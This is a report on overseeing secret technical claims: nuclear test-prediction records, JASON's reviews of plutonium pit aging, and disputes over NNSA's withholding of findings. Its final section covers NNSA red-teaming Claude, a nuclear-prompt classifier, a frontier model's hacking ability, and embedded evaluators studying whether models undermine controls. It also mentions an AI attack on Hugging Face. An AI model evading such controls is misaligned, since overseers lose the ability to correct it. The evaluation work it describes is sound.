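Eardley and colleagues suggested another way to judge the experts without releasing any weapon design. They imagined a member of Congress asking, "Why should we believe what you say?" They noted that NASA had put the chance of a fatal space shuttle crash at one in 100,000 before two shuttles were lost. They proposed counting the nuclear tests that had surprised their planners, either by giving the wrong yield or by giving a yield when nobody expected one. From informal conversations with laboratory staff, they guessed that about 24 of nearly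 1,200 tests, or 2 percent, had been such surprises. They suggested that a historian from outside the weapons program make a careful count and that the government publish the result.

This would give outsiders a record of how often weapon scientists had been wrong, which a signature does not. But the 2 percent figure is only a guess, and it came from the people being examined. It also applies to designers who were predicting tests of fairly new devices. Their successors have to predict how warheads that are much older will behave, and almost none of them has seen a prediction checked against a nuclear test.

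### The debate over testing since October 2025

On October 30, 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programs. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the tests under discussion were system tests and would not involve nuclear explosions. The directors' letters deal with technical problems in the stockpile, so they can't settle an argument for testing based on what other countries are doing.

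The U.S. Code bans underground nuclear tests after September 30, 1996, but lifts the ban once a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after that date. India and Pakistan both did so in May 1998, so on a plain reading the ban has had no force since then. Other parts of the same chapter still favor maintaining the weapons without tests, and one goal of the stockpile management program is to make a return to testing less likely. Congress kept this language when it reorganized the chapter in December 2025, seven weeks after Trump's announcement. The reorganization mainly rearranged existing law, so it is weak evidence of what Congress thought about the announcement.

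The technical case for testing is that uncertainty may grow as small changes accumulate in old warheads. Senior NNSA officials made this argument to GAO in the 2000s, though they used it to support a replacement warhead that would not need a test. A nuclear test might also reveal a failure that nobody had anticipated, as the cold test of the W80 did. But Eardley and colleagues concluded that even renewed testing could not produce enough data to draw confident statistical conclusions about the nuclear package. A few explosions could show that particular warheads worked, but the laboratories would still need QMU or something like it to judge the rest.

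The directors' first reports after Trump's announcement were due on December 1, 2025, and the president had until March 15, 2026, to forward them to Congress. Their next reports were due on December 1, 2026. In each, the directors had to state whether any nuclear test was necessary or would be valuable, but their answers are classified.

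## How long plutonium pits last: three JASON reviews, 2006–2026

The pits in American warheads are now older than any that the laboratories exploded in a nuclear test, as GAO noted in 2024. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made almost all of them between 1978 and 1989. When the laboratory directors vouch for these pits in their yearly letters, they have no nuclear test results for plutonium of that age. JASON has reviewed the laboratories' work on pit aging three times.

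How long pits last affects one of the most expensive projects in the weapons program. Rocky Flats could make up to 1,200 pits a year, but it shut down in 1989 after federal agents investigated its environmental violations. Los Alamos has since made about 30 pits for the stockpile. Under a 2018 plan, NNSA intends to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Liang (2026) reported in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that NNSA's working estimate for the Savannah River factory alone was $25 billion.

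The table shows how much depends on the lifetime. It assumes 4,000 warheads, roughly the size of the stockpile in 2018, and steady replacement.

| Minimum pit lifetime | Year the oldest pits reach it | Pits needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 2023 | 89 |
| 60 years | 2038 | 67 |
| 85 years | 2063 | 47 |
| 100 years | 2078 | 40 |
| 150 years | 2128 | 27 |

Actual production would have to be less even, because Rocky Flats made the pits within about a decade, so they will reach any age limit close together. In Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* (2018), Donald Cook, a former head of NNSA's weapons programs, accepted a rate of 40 pits a year for a 100-year lifetime but said the late start raised the figure to 65 or 70.

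### Why plutonium ages

A plutonium-239 nucleus decays by emitting an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and turning into uranium. The decay knocks neighboring atoms out of place in the metal's crystal. The alpha particle picks up two electrons as it comes to rest and becomes helium gas, which collects in tiny bubbles. About half a percent of a pit's alloy is plutonium-241, which has a half-life of 14.4 years and decays into americium, an element that fissions less readily.

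Changes in composition are the easiest part of pit aging to predict. In *Pit Lifetime*, the public version of JASON's 2006 review, Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) calculated that if only composition changed, pits would last from several hundred to more than a thousand years, depending on the weapon's margin.

Damage to the crystal caused more concern. Most pits use a form of plutonium called the delta phase, which a little gallium keeps stable. At room temperature, delta plutonium can partly change into the alpha phase, and the two differ in volume by nearly 20 percent. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*, scientists worried that accumulated damage might set off this change and crack the metal. They also worried about void swelling, in which radiation opens cavities in a metal and makes it expand, as happens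 in nuclear reactors. Any of these changes could alter how a pit compresses when the explosive around it goes off, and so reduce the primary's yield.

Some of the atoms that decay displaces in plutonium also drift back into place, a process called annealing, so the damage builds up more slowly than it would from decay alone.

### Aging plutonium faster

The laboratories could not wait a century to observe aging, so they mixed some plutonium-238 into the plutonium they were testing. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of about 88 years, compared with about 24,000 years for plutonium-239, so adding a few percent greatly increases the rate of damage. Los Alamos National Laboratory expected the spiked metal to age the equivalent of 60 years in four years.

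The method's weakness is that spiking speeds up the decay but not the annealing, which depends on time and temperature, so a sample with 60 years of damage has had only four years to anneal. The scientists therefore kept samples at different temperatures to try to match the annealing in a real pit. JASON found that spiked and naturally aged plutonium changed in similar ways, including in density and strength.

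Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Plutonium at 150 Years* (2012) describes how independent teams at the two design laboratories tested both kinds of metal. The naturally aged samples came from pits 15 to 44 years old. The laboratories also reanalyzed old nuclear tests that had used pits of various ages, and simulated primaries in which the plutonium's properties changed with time.

According to the National Academies, both laboratories adopted a suggestion from an outside expert on nuclear fuel. The expert had probably seen similar problems before, because radiation also damages reactor materials.

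### From margin to lifetime

The laboratories used QMU, their method of comparing margins with uncertainties, to turn these results into lifetimes. Hemley and colleagues described the calculation in simple terms. A primary starts with a margin M₀, which shrinks by an amount S each year, and an uncertainty U₀, which grows if scientists are unsure of S. The pit's lifetime T is the age at which the margin no longer exceeds the uncertainty:

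M(T) = U(T)

If scientists know the rate of loss well, this gives T = (M₀ − U₀)/S.

Suppose that a new primary has a margin of 3 units of energy and an uncertainty of 2.1, the invented figures used earlier to explain QMU. If it loses 0.006 units of margin a year, its lifetime is roughly 146 years. If the yearly loss is also uncertain by 0.006 units, and the uncertainties combine by root-sum-square, the lifetime falls to 125 years. But if the laboratory adds the original uncertainties directly, they total 3.6, which exceeds the margin, so the primary fails even when new.

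Hemley and colleagues warned that for a weapon with little margin, different ways of handling errors give different lifetimes, so the estimate may depend more on the method than on the plutonium. They concluded that weapons with large margins would keep those margins for more than 100 years and that aging mattered less than managing margins.

### The 2006 review

Before the study, the government had long assumed that plutonium would become unreliable after 45 to 60 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plutonium in nukes found to last longer*. By that estimate, the oldest pits would have begun to reach their limit in the 2020s. Nuclear Watch, a New Mexico watchdog group, says it asked Senator Jeff Bingaman for a law requiring an independent review by people with the necessary clearances. Congress passed one, and JASON did the review.

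The two laboratories had until September 30, 2006, to give NNSA lifetimes for the main pit types. JASON followed their work for two years. It heard general briefings in July 2004 and January 2005, then examined the laboratories' use of old test data in January 2006 and their statistics that April. In June the laboratories presented their procedures and most of their lifetime estimates for specific weapons. This schedule let JASON criticize the methods while the scientists still had time to change them, and JASON reported that the laboratories had responded to its earlier recommendations.

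NNSA asked JASON whether the laboratories had identified the properties that mattered, whether spiked samples were a credible substitute for old plutonium, and whether the lifetime for each weapon was "scientifically valid and defensible". The 13 authors, who included Sidney Drell, made no measurements of their own. They found that the laboratories had a valid framework and had extracted all the information on aging they could from the old test data. They saw no sign of void swelling and had theoretical reasons to think it would never occur in delta plutonium.

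JASON concluded that most primary types "have credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" with regard to plutonium aging. The laboratories had proposed or begun corrective measures for the others, which the public version does not identify. A minimum lifetime is the age up to which the evidence supports confidence in a pit, and the pit may work for much longer.

NNSA published the result on November 29, 2006, the day it sent JASON's review to Congress. NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) reported that the laboratories estimated most pits would last at least 85 years. JASON was thus somewhat more confident than the laboratory scientists whose work it reviewed.

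JASON was less sure how aging affects plutonium during an implosion. Slow laboratory tests showed that the metal gets stronger with age, but an implosion deforms it far faster, and nobody knew whether the results applied. The laboratories had used a conservative estimate of this effect, but JASON cautioned that they had not yet accounted for "potentially larger effects that might act in the opposite direction." It wanted experiments on how aging affects strength, along with samples aged by the equivalent of several centuries. Most urgently, it recommended that the estimated lifetimes for several weapons be peer reviewed within weeks. The laboratories had largely completed that review by the time the public version of the report appeared.

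### Los Alamos disagrees

In 2008 the secretaries of energy and defense put the best estimate of minimum pit life at 85 to 100 years, but wrote that the country would still have to plan to replace many pits. Livermore kept testing its spiked samples, and in 2012, according to Arms Control Today, a senior official there said the samples had shown "no unexpected aging issues" up to an equivalent age of 150 years.

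In a reply published by the Los Alamos Study Group, Los Alamos National Laboratory objected that Livermore's article covered only phase stability and void swelling, and only under ambient conditions. The objection was reasonable because a pit has to work under the pressures of an implosion.

In 2018 the director of Los Alamos, Terry Wallace, told Physics Today that "we disagree significantly" with JASON. He said that aging also involved the way plutonium interacts with other parts of the weapon, and that a burst of neutrons from an enemy's missile defenses might destroy an old pit but leave a new one unharmed. Los Alamos was the only American laboratory that could make pits, so it stood to gain from a decision to replace them.

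Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium expert who directed Los Alamos until 1997, said that scientists at the two laboratories had disagreed about aging but had come under pressure to reach a consensus that JASON could review. If he was right, JASON never saw some of the disagreements that would have helped it decide what to examine, and the government lost much of the benefit of having two laboratories. Hecker also blamed the 2006 review for a "dramatic decline" in research on aging, and said that Los Alamos researchers had since reinterpreted underground experiments in a way that suggested the lifetime estimates needed revision.

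### The 2019 letter

Congress then asked for an update. In a cover letter to a Senate subcommittee, NNSA (2020) explained that the request was too broad for JASON to fulfill in one summer. NNSA, JASON and Senate staff agreed to start with a short first phase and then decide whether a full study was needed. The laboratories presented their research program to JASON only briefly.

JASON wrote a short public letter dated November 23, 2019, and put its formal findings in a secret appendix. It gave no new estimates of pit lifetimes. It wrote that research on aging and its effects had "not been sufficiently prioritized over the past decade". It also said that existing assessments did not indicate "any impending issues for the stockpile", but that the computer codes might not be valid for very old pits.

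JASON ended the letter by urging the government to restore pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible" while the research continued. It reasoned that new factories and expertise would take a long time to build. Even under the most favorable circumstances, the stockpile would come to include some 80-year-old pits.

ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020) quoted the letter's call for production that January, though it also reported that JASON saw no impending problem. In April NNSA told the Senate that it agreed with JASON and was on a path to making at least 80 pits a year during 2030. JASON had not mentioned 80 pits or any other number. NNSA had chosen its two-site plan in 2018, so the letter gave officials independent support for a decision they had already made.

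Thom Mason, Wallace's successor at Los Alamos, took the argument further in 2021. He said the laboratory could not prove that 40-year-old pits would fail, "but we also can't prove that they will work", and that the solution was to make new ones immediately. This reverses the usual burden of proof. It also makes the case for replacing old pits look stronger when research on them is weak.

Scientific American's opinion article *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal* suggested that NNSA might prefer not to know how long pits last, but there is little evidence of a deliberate choice. An NNSA official confirmed for the article that a lack of data had prevented a new estimate, and a second advisory committee had criticized the research program in 2018. Congress then told the agency to write a ten-year research plan, which NNSA submitted in September 2021. GAO estimated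 that the planned research would cost about $1 billion, excluding the new facilities it depends on.

### The 2026 review

In the energy and water appropriations act for fiscal year 2024, Congress ordered a full JASON study to evaluate the research on pit lifetimes and what that research was likely to achieve. JASON's unclassified summary, *Plutonium Aging*, is dated March 25, 2026, and has two pages of text.

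JASON's central finding is that the plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly". The degradation scientists have observed does "not call into question present weapons performance". JASON credited the first five years of the research plan with many significant achievements, including direct comparisons of new and aged plutonium.

The summary is less reassuring about the future. Tests before 2010 had shown no decline in the properties that matter to a weapon, but scientists have since seen some effects of aging in plutonium as old as that in the stockpile and in artificially aged samples. JASON gave no lifetime in years and neither repeated nor withdrew the 100-year figure. It expected the laboratories to deliver updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030 if the research received enough money and priority.

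Some of the most important experiments are late. NNSA is installing instruments in Nevada to study plutonium during subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress the metal without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. One of them, an accelerator called Scorpius, will take X-ray images of the implosion. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office reported in a letter that Scorpius had been delayed four years, to 2033. If that date holds, its images will not be available for the 2030 assessments. JASON wanted the experiments to start before fiscal year 2030 if possible and no later than 2035.

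JASON also warned about some statistical analyses, especially those using historical data from experiments not designed to detect aging. It called them "multivariate, difficult, and risky" and said they needed thorough documentation and rigorous external peer review before they influenced major decisions. The summary doesn't identify the analyses, so a public reader can't tell whether the warning refers to work like the Los Alamos reinterpretation that Hecker had mentioned. If it does, it is a significant criticism.

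JASON advised NNSA to give priority to the subcritical experiments "along with establishing pit production capabilities", which it wrote "may be needed to provide options to mitigate any future aging-related issues". It still recommended restoring production, but without the urgency it had expressed in 2019. It again did not say how many pits the country should be able to make.

### How the summary became public

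A notice on JASON's unclassified summary limited it to NNSA and its contractors. Meanwhile, NNSA was asking the public to comment on a larger production plan. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (2026) reported that NNSA, in its draft environmental statement, considered making up to 80 pits a year at Los Alamos and 125 at Savannah River.

The table combines that report, the dates on the document, and the chronology in SRS Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026). SRS Watch monitors the Savannah River Site and is suing over the environmental statement.

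| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 25 | JASON dates its summary |
| April 10 | NNSA publishes the draft environmental statement |
| July 6 | Lawyers for SRS Watch and other plaintiffs ask NNSA to release the summary |
| July 15 | NNSA's copy for requesters becomes public, with both pages of text blank |
| July 16 | The period for public comments ends |
| August 7 | NNSA releases the text |

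The July 6 letter said that NNSA had already ignored requests from members of Congress. The Union of Concerned Scientists and Nuclear Watch had requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act. NNSA redacted the text under an exemption for internal deliberations, although the notice on the cover gave "Critical Technology" as the reason for restricting it. The copy released in August still carried that notice.

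The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) noted that the summaries of both earlier reviews had been public. Dylan Spaulding, the group's senior scientist, questioned whether NNSA was suppressing analyses that conflicted with its program. He argued that the agency would have wanted to release the study if it supported NNSA.

### Competing interpretations

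NNSA released its environmental statement about two weeks after the date on JASON's summary. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026), the agency wrote that many aging pits would need replacement "in the coming years" to keep the stockpile safe and reliable. It also rejected relying only on the more than 15,000 existing pits, partly because those pits are aging too. JASON's summary does not support so definite a forecast about replacing pits. It does support a more modest version of NNSA's case, that the country needs some production capacity in case the 2030 assessments turn out badly, because a factory would take many years to build.

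The watchdog groups also overstated their case. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), Spaulding said JASON had found that aging posed no risk to the integrity of the existing stockpile, but JASON had limited its finding to present performance. Nuclear Watch New Mexico saw "little, if any, change since 2006", despite the aging effects observed after 2010. SRS Watch wrote that JASON had not made production a priority, but JASON put production in the same sentence as the experiments that NNSA "must prioritize". The groups were right that JASON had dropped its call for speed and had not supported making 205 pits a year.

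The critics also have ties to JASON. Richard Garwin, a longtime JASON member, and Frank von Hippel wrote the foreword to Spaulding's *Plutonium Pit Production* (2025). Raymond Jeanloz, who co-wrote the 2006 review, was one of the experts who commented on Spaulding's draft, though Spaulding noted that this did not imply agreement. Such people know the subject unusually well, but their support does not independently confirm JASON's findings.

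Plutonium aging is only part of the argument for new pits. Garwin and von Hippel wrote that NNSA's first new warheads would be 800 W87-1s for land-based missiles, although the military already had enough modern warheads to put one on each missile. They explained that the larger number would keep open the option of putting three on each. In 2018 an NNSA spokesperson said that classified factors other than aging had determined the goal of 80 pits a year. Even if JASON found that every existing pit would last 200 years, that would not settle whether the country should build the new warheads.

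### When the sponsor controls publication

NNSA kept the 2026 summary from the public even though JASON had written it without classified information. The agency had ordered the study on Congress's behalf and controlled who could read the result. In 1995 the Energy Department also withheld JASON's unclassified test-ban summary, until a senator quoted from it.

NNSA has not always hidden inconvenient findings. In 2006 it announced the 100-year lifetime finding, and critics immediately used it against a proposed pit factory. In 2026 it withheld text that included advice it could have quoted in its own favor. The redaction may have come from excessive caution rather than a plan to mislead, but it encouraged outsiders to suspect something worse than the document contained.

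The timing did more damage, because NNSA released the text three weeks after the comment period ended. People who wanted to challenge the agency's claims about aging therefore could not cite JASON's latest findings. SRS Watch asked NNSA to accept further comments. A fixed publication date, like the deadlines Congress set for the laboratory directors' yearly reports, would have prevented the problem.

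A sponsor's control over publication also affects how much readers should trust the published reviews. Suppose half of all reviews favor an agency, and it publishes all of those but only a quarter of the rest. Four-fifths of the published reviews will then favor the agency, even if every reviewer was honest and competent. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many reviews the agency has withheld.

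The watchdog groups knew to ask for the missing review because Congress had ordered it in a public law. A study that NNSA had commissioned for its own use would have been easier to overlook. Even so, as of October 2026 NNSA had released only the summary, according to Spaulding and Asplund (2026) in *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*.

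## Secret tests of AI models and the outsiders allowed to check them

NNSA, which blacked out JASON's summary on plutonium aging in 2026, has also tested whether the Claude AI models, made by the private company Anthropic, could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Each side has to keep secrets from the other. NNSA can't show uncleared engineers what a correct answer about weapon design looks like, and Anthropic has to protect its users' conversations.

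Anthropic and OpenAI also make claims about how well their models can hack computers or speed up AI research. They withhold some of the evidence, partly because it could help criminals or competitors. In these areas, the companies themselves mostly decide what to keep secret and which outsiders may see it.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

The tests began in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA acted as a red team, trying to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal information that could help someone develop a weapon. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment.

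The secure setting probably allowed more realistic tests. A weapon designer's question can reveal a secret even if the answer is useless, so NNSA's experts could not safely type their best questions into the public version of Claude. The secure setting also gave NNSA most of the control. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff did the red teaming for a year before the two organizations started working on a remedy.

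Anthropic has published more about that safeguard than about the test results. Firstpost noted in 2024 that the company had disclosed no findings. In its later account of the partnership, Anthropic did not say whether Claude ever gave NNSA a seriously dangerous answer. Building the safeguard suggests that both sides took the risk seriously, but they might have built it as a precaution even if the results were reassuring.

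### A safeguard built from a secret list

The safeguard is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a low enough level of security classification for Anthropic's staff to read, and Anthropic built the classifier from it. To test the classifier without real conversations, Anthropic started with NNSA's example prompts and generated more. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, and Anthropic improved it and repeated the process.

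In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. The missed prompts were 5.2 percent of the weapons prompts and 3.8 percent of the whole set, so weapons prompts made up about 73 percent of the total (0.038 ÷ 0.052). If the set had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. With so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

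Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations about nuclear topics is dangerous, and that the classifier catches about 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag about 95 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

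When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some discussions of nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice but did not publish error rates for real conversations.

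NNSA knows far more about nuclear weapons than Anthropic does, and it has an interest in keeping weapon designs secret. But its parent, the Energy Department, is also Anthropic's partner. When Anthropic announced further work with the department, it listed the classifier and the introduction of Claude at Lawrence Livermore among their past projects. Officials who want that partnership to grow may be reluctant to embarrass the company in public. Since the red-team results are secret, outsiders can't tell whether this has had any effect.

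### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, a program to secure important software, along with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Anthropic claimed a leap in the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software, and to develop exploits, which use a known weakness to crash a program or take control of it.

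In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a skeptic who thought the model "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate it. The skeptic was also unsure how much humans had helped the model find the vulnerabilities.

Some outsiders could evaluate Mythos Preview, however, including the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that had tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. But the journalist Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

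### What Epoch AI found in the public evidence

Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It considered the two skills separately.

For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend in earlier models since the start of 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

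Newer and harder benchmarks showed a large difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI found that critics had good reasons to argue that Mythos Preview was no better. Several published scores came from an early internal version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and not from the stronger version that Glasswing participants received. Scores on some benchmarks were also so close to the maximum that they could barely distinguish two strong models.

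The index still depended on scores that most people couldn't reproduce. On ExploitBench, one of the newer benchmarks, Epoch AI had full records of other models' attempts but only average scores for Mythos Preview. Another of the four benchmarks behind much of the improvement was Anthropic's own. But AISI's simulations and two other outside benchmarks also showed big jumps, which makes the claim about exploits much more credible than Anthropic's word alone would.

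The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations and found 142 percent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. The browser maker Mozilla rated the model equal to elite security researchers, though the model had not found entirely new kinds of flaw.

However, organizations were also spending much more on the search, which would probably have turned up more flaws even with an older model. A startup called AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and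 the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear. It seemed better than earlier models mainly at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. A fairer test would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same software and budget. Only people with access to the model, such as Glasswing participants, could run that comparison.

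Companies usually repair a software vulnerability and then record it publicly, so part of the evidence behind a secret claim comes out within months. This makes such claims easier to review than claims about warheads, whose weaknesses can stay classified for as long as the warheads are in service, and often longer.

### Why reviewers want to work inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gave the example of an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose well before the final version of a model existed,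 so testing that version could not have caught it. Apollo also noted that safety depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors a model everywhere it uses it.

Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But its argument resembles a lesson from the W84 warhead, that a test of one version at one time may miss what happens to another. The warhead's production version fell short although the development version had worked.

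In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, comparing the arrangement to the way regulators place supervisors inside banks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise that month. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), its signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

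### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. METR would examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasized that Anthropic could not veto those conclusions.

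METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, with less access. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered a February 2026 company report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. A reviewer who relies on the company for information has to know what to ask for, as JASON's members do with their sponsor. Someone who can use the company's internal tools is more likely to find evidence that nobody thought to provide.

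Three weeks after the October announcement, METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models did most of the work of building their successors, progress might become too fast for people to control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

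METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August report, which was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

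Anthropic's public wording may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. Roy Woodruff had objected to similar wording in Edward Teller's letters about the X-ray laser. Livermore's director stopped Woodruff from sending his written corrections, but METR could publish its disagreement.

### How much Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster.

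METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly how much was missing but couldn't check METR's reasoning. This was a serious loss because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both METR and Anthropic researchers were quite uncertain about it, and another expert might have read it differently.

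METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in its assessment, a broader power than EconoTimes described when it reported that redactions covered certain sensitive findings. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so Anthropic could remove most of the evidence for a conclusion, though it could not stop METR from publishing the conclusion itself.

Redactions had been much less of a problem in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access may explain the change since then. The more of a company's commercial secrets evaluators see, the more their conclusions depend on facts the company won't publish.

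### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named the organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will study OpenAI's internal tests of alignment, or how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in detail, and the table compares them with METR's at Anthropic.

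| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk assessments, including the speedup of AI research | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Internal tools, much as an employee would use them | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Redactions | Anthropic can redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information |
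| Other limits on publishing | No veto | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but free computing, equipment and workspace |

Transluce's assessment was due to start in early December and last six weeks. OpenAI had to approve the staff involved, and it decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

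The restriction on internal models keeps some of the most useful information from the public. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and Apollo argues that some of the worst dangers arise before release. If Transluce finds a serious problem in that model, it can tell the board committee but can't publish the result. The committee is therefore in a similar position to the cleared officials who receive the laboratory directors' yearly letters.

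Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. This includes whether training encourages such behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from a model's reasoning. Apollo, too, may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

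Other researchers thought the arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots," but that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to them and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

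A whistleblower would probably be reluctant to speak under that rule. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for such assessments existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

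### Money, friendship and the power to leave

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they sell model use. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens worth millions of dollars compromise METR's independence. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

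Gyges also raised two practical objections. METR had about 35 employees to check a company with thousands, and Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked, which a bank can't do with a government supervisor.

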